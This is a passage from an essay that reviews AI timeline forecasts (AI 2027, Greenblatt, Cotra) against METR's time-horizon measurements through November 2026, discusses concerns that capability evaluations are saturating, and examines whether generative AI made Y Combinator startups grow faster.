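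Oddly, running the model backwards also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. A graph in the scenario, which readers took for the forecast, did not come from the model. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier.

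Lifland had already revised the model in May, mainly to allow for diminishing returns in software research, which moved his median forecast from the time-horizon method to February 2029. titotal's check of the model against the past then helped expose a bug in the code for the research speedup. Halfway to a superhuman coder, algorithmic progress should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later, and all the corrections together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid titotal $500 and rejected most of the other criticisms.

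The AI 2027 forecasters stood by the superexponential curve and now thought they should have given it a probability above 45%. They responded to the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. That answers the example, but the forecast date still depends on an assumption that no data support, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

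Lifland added a version of the skills argument, that long projects depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over between long projects better than specialised knowledge does. He also tested his intuitions by guessing how hard various doublings are. His guesses implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, but 30% easier between weeks and years. If he is right, most of the acceleration comes at lengths that METR's tasks don't reach, so the measurements up to 2025 are hardly evidence for or against it. AI Futures Project accepted that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and relied on the conceptual arguments instead.

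Jacob Hilton, another critic, thought this was far too generous. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, he called it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements more than about 5%. His claim was about the data, and one of the AI 2027 forecasters mostly agreed with him that they show little.

An AI 2027 author complained in a comment on titotal's Substack that people hated the superexponential curve even though it hardly affected the result, and that a faster exponential would have avoided the criticism. This may be true of the RE-Bench method, which relies less on the curve. In the time-horizon method, though, a steady trend would have to double every 2.3 months to fit Lifland's 16.3 doublings into the same 37 months. METR sided with titotal on this point in January 2026. In a note, it granted that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but called the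 AI 2027 group's model "highly sensitive" to how superexponential the growth will be, which there is little data on.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extended the same trend in August 2025 with almost no acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He thought slightly superexponential growth was plausible in that period and expected it to matter more later.

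With one more doubling, Greenblatt's forecast reaches a work-month in mid-2028. Kokotajlo's curve reaches a work-month in May 2028 if the first doubling takes seven months, so the two forecasts are nearly the same up to that point. If the first doubling takes four months, Kokotajlo's horizon becomes unbounded at about the time Greenblatt's reaches a work-month. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether the fast growth since 2024 was already the start of superexponential growth. Greenblatt also thought horizons would mean little once the 80% horizon passed one month, which would make the end of Kokotajlo's curve hard to test.

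He later found that he had underestimated how much horizons differ between kinds of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check had become about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or two years of progress at 170 days per doubling. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons were a half to a third as long as METR's. He concluded that progress in 2026 would be faster than he had thought.

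### From time horizons to measured acceleration

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecast with a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The milestone also changed to the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a somewhat weaker requirement than a superhuman coder.

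In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to four, and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The second change is pure judgement, and at four months per doubling it brings the date forward by about half a year.

By August the group no longer wanted to depend on the time horizon alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that different views on superexponential growth led to vastly different predictions. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' engineers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and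 assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would need an uplift of 20, so the excess must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

All three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, which makes the agreement less impressive. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland wrote in the AI Futures Project's update that he was glad to have distrusted the original model. He had moved its date from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and 2030 now looked more accurate.

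In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody substantially slows development on purpose. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

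The main reason was a new METR estimate that did not come from time horizons. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), says METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR combined the results of many tests into one index and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so progress would be 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speedup by November 2026.

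The five simple models in the November post extrapolate measures such as AI's skill at choosing research directions and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. None uses the time horizon. Most of them point to the second half of 2027, with one as late as mid-2028. The update makes the dispute about the 10% less important, because the forecasters now had an estimate of AI-driven acceleration instead of an assumption. But the estimate is uncertain too. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports that METR's 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, and at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and METR's public report doesn't include the evidence for its conclusion that faster growth in computing power can't account for the change.

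## How the trend has held up, and West's search for it in startup growth

When West posted the study in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. By November 2026 METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours, whereas a doubling every seven months would have given only seven hours.

At first the speed-up looked modest. In August 2025 Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. He had thought that much more training on programming tasks might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but the horizon of OpenAI's new GPT-5 was only a little over two hours.

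### Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Cotra's forecast

In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, for a total of 228. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an error range of 170 to 729 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was almost unchanged at 60 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 2.4 times in the nine months between the two models, or once every 3.7 months. Even the low end of the range for Opus 4.5 is above the 146 minutes that doubling every seven months would have produced.

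Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The six-year doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

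On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

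The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the revised suite, one reader observed that the model's 80% horizon lay on the same straight line as earlier models'. Others took this as a sign that noise had inflated the 50% figure, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too. Cotra did not take the exact number literally either, but she may have changed her forecast too much. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original median and far below 100. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

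### The November 2026 measurements

METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

The table compares this with several forecasts that all start from one hour in March 2025.

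| Each doubling takes | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 7 months at first, then 10% less each time | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 95 hours |
| METR's measurement | up to 27 hours |

Steady four-month doublings come closest to the measurement. Kokotajlo's superexponential curve gives far too much growth if the first doubling takes four months and far too little if it takes seven, but a first doubling of 5.1 months gives about 27 hours, so the measurement doesn't rule the curve out. On that curve the doubling time would now be about 3.1 months, while steady growth from one hour to 27 implies 4.2 months. METR's figure of 3.6 months is between the two. The two curves reach a horizon of one work-month within about four months of each other, in the summer and autumn of 2027, but only Kokotajlo's reaches an unbounded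 horizon, in the middle of 2029.

Starting from the newest measurement instead, a work-month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away:

$$\log_2\frac{167}{27} \approx 2.6$$

At 3.6 months each, those doublings take a little over nine months and end in September 2027. At the old pace of seven months, they take 18 months and end in the late spring of 2028. Both dates are before the range METR gave in 2025, which began in late 2028.

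This assumes that an hour means the same thing on the March 2025 and November 2026 tasks, which nobody has shown. But the conclusion that growth sped up could still hold even if the mismatch is fairly large. If the new horizon of 27 hours is double what it should be, the average doubling time since March 2025 is still only 5.3 months. The horizon would have to be nearly four times what it should be to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

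A reanalysis published on 29 November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also found the trend's slope more robust than its level. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the new pace, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date when the horizon reaches a work-month by a little over four months.

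ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope. METR may have used more skilled people to measure how long the harder tasks take. If so, the measured times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in the difficulty scale matters less for this period, because the best models had passed it by March 2025.

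*METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained on its successes. METR's November figure doesn't show this slowdown yet. Ord had also predicted a slowdown, and West asked him on the EA Forum whether straight-line progress to the end of 2026 would be evidence against it. Ord replied that he expected only a bit of slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount from 2027. He also wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising because developers were using more computing power on each task.

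### Work that is harder to score

Models are improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks too, but they are much weaker there. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgement about what is worth doing. That judgement matters for AI research, and companies can't easily train it with automatic checks.

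Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time-horizon trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. He extended METR's chart using a combined benchmark score and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure was about 12 minutes.

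Naam's ratio is probably too large. METR measured 27 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, so a fairer benchmark figure is 4.5 to 7 hours. That is still 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. An 80% horizon on real requests can also be misleadingly short if some are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the gap will widen, and forecasters can't treat it as a fixed delay.

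### West's "eval singularity"

In February 2026 West posted a short note called "The AI Eval Singularity is Near". He wrote that AI capabilities seemed to double every four to seven months while people's ability to measure them grew much more slowly, so at some point capabilities must outgrow the tests. He thought this had more or less happened already in cybersecurity, in AI research, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He said it might be temporary, but that the people involved seemed "pretty worried".

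West supported this with quotations about saturated evaluations, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluation is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. It can still show that a model is capable, but not that the model falls short of a dangerous level.

METR's own records are good evidence for his argument. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the longest horizon grew from one hour to more than five. Over the same period, METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number that people had completed while being timed fell from six to five. In May, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts its measurements, that any above 16 hours were unreliable. The page also listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, without measured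 horizons. Evaluating one model takes at least a week or two.

Measurement falls behind partly because of cost. If three people each attempt ten 27-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 810 hours, or about five work-months. Ten month-long tasks would take 30 work-months, and the cost doubles each time the horizon does. Having experts guess how long the tasks take humans is cheaper, but those times are not measurements.

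Cotra raised a deeper problem, which is that there may be few truly long tasks to test. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are also bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If this were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs planning the work and others doing the parts. She thinks this approach probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. At METR's new pace, the 50% horizon would reach 80 hours in May 2027. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it.

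METR's November tasks partly address West's worry. They let METR measure checkable work beyond the old 16-hour limit, and models still do badly on the judgement tasks, so those are clearly not saturated. However, experts have to spend time judging the models' answers, and the results don't convert into a time horizon. The tasks are about AI research, so they don't settle what West said about cybersecurity and weapons. At the current rate of growth, a suite that was reliable up to a full work-month would last only until the following September.

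### Y Combinator startups before and after ChatGPT

West also looked for signs of AI progress in startup growth, because some people had asked him to return to earning to give (making money to donate it) and he was considering founding another company. Startups usually take six to ten years to find a buyer or go public. That is a problem for founders who expect AI to automate all human labour in less than ten years, unless AI also makes startups grow faster. Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator, had said that AI was making recent batches of companies grow by 10% a week. That would be 140-fold growth over a year.

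For his 2025 study, *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly*, West listed all the companies Y Combinator had backed. He had Claude Haiku 3.5 search the web for each company's valuation in the years after the programme, adjusted the figures for inflation, and checked a random sample and the top companies himself. He compared the batches from 2023 onwards with earlier ones, using the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a rough dividing line between companies that did and did not use generative AI.

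| | Batches before 2023 | Batches from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation after one year | $13.3 million | $7.9 million |
| Share of companies with one-year data | 66% | 34% |
| Companies in the one-year top 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Average valuation after two years | $46.1 million | $13.3 million |
| Share of companies with two-year data | 84% | 16% |
| Companies in the two-year top 20 | 19 | 1 |

If newer companies had been as likely as older ones to reach the top 20, about seven would have done so after one year and three after two. The probability of one or none doing so would have been about 0.3% after one year and 15% after two, so only the one-year result is hard to explain by luck.

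West noted that private companies often don't publish their valuations and that Claude sometimes confused companies with similar names. He trusted the top-20 lists more than the averages because the largest companies disclose more and Y Combinator now accepts far more companies at a time. He also said that the best-known AI startups, such as Anthropic and Cursor, never went through the programme, and that higher interest rates might have pushed valuations down.

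His lists suggest the last point matters a lot. Ten of the 20 most valuable companies after two years came from the 2019 to 2021 batches, so investors set most of those valuations in 2021 and 2022, around the peak of a venture capital boom. West concluded that even on the most favourable reading, AI had helped startups less than factors like interest rates had hurt them, so the benefit was "relatively small". But if the end of the boom did a lot of damage, AI's benefit could have been large and still smaller than that damage.

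Valuation is also different from growth in sales. West acknowledged that data from the payments company Stripe showed AI companies increasing their revenue faster, and suggested that poor profit margins might keep their valuations down. When he cross-posted the study to LessWrong on 1 September as Xodarap (2025), a commenter called AnthonyC suggested another explanation, that AI may bring in revenue sooner but make a product easier to copy, which lowers what investors will pay. AnthonyC added that Tan had been talking about growth during the three-month programme, and that this growth might not last two years. West had cited figures from Carta, which manages startups' share records, in support of his findings. But by March 2026 Carta's Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, was reporting record revenue growth at startups built around AI.

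West repeated the study in 2026 and concluded that AI still wasn't making Y Combinator companies grow faster. He said the newer companies, including the programme's fastest ever to reach a billion-dollar valuation, were "arguably growing a bit faster", but that the difference was small compared with the variation between companies. A reader called Dan objected that a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and that the data may just be too noisy to show it.

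West then asked Claude Opus to check. None of the measures in his post showed a significant difference, but after adjusting for age, companies from after ChatGPT's release were worth 1.5 times as much on a log scale, with a p-value of 0.001. A log scale reduces the influence of a few giant companies, so the result reflects typical startups better than a top-20 list does. West changed the post's title to say that the companies weren't growing "much" faster.

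That still saves little time. If a company doubles in value every year, being worth 1.5 times as much at the same age puts it seven months ahead, on a path of six to ten years. The comparison also can't show how much of the higher valuation comes from better companies and how much from investors' enthusiasm for anything involving AI.

### Fast horizons and slow startups

Slow startup growth and a fast-rising time horizon are compatible, partly because of timing. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes in March 2023. The companies with two years of data in West's first study had therefore spent most of that time with models that could do only very short tasks. Readers made a similar point, and one said that AI coding had felt very different since the spring of 2025. This explanation gets weaker every year, as companies spend more time with models that can do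 longer tasks.

A startup also has to find customers, win their trust and hire people, and these won't speed up tenfold even if coding does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that at AI companies, where researchers also need computing power for experiments, AI might have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Nobody has measured coding's share of a startup's growth, but if it were a fifth in a model like Cotra's, a tenfold speed-up in coding would multiply growth by only $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6.

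Competition can hide the rest of the gain, because when every startup has the same AI, customers may get better and cheaper software without any one company becoming more valuable. A reader asked West why startups were worth about as much as in 2019 if AI made developers ten times as productive. West questioned whether that was true and said he hadn't found a good dataset to settle it.

For someone forecasting how soon AI will transform the economy, West's startup studies are a useful warning that large gains on software tasks can take years to show up in company values. They are much less informative about when AI will automate AI research, because an AI company can use a better model on its own work as soon as it has one, without first selling anything. The time horizon is more relevant to that forecast, although models' poor results on judgement tasks are a reason not to rely on it alone.
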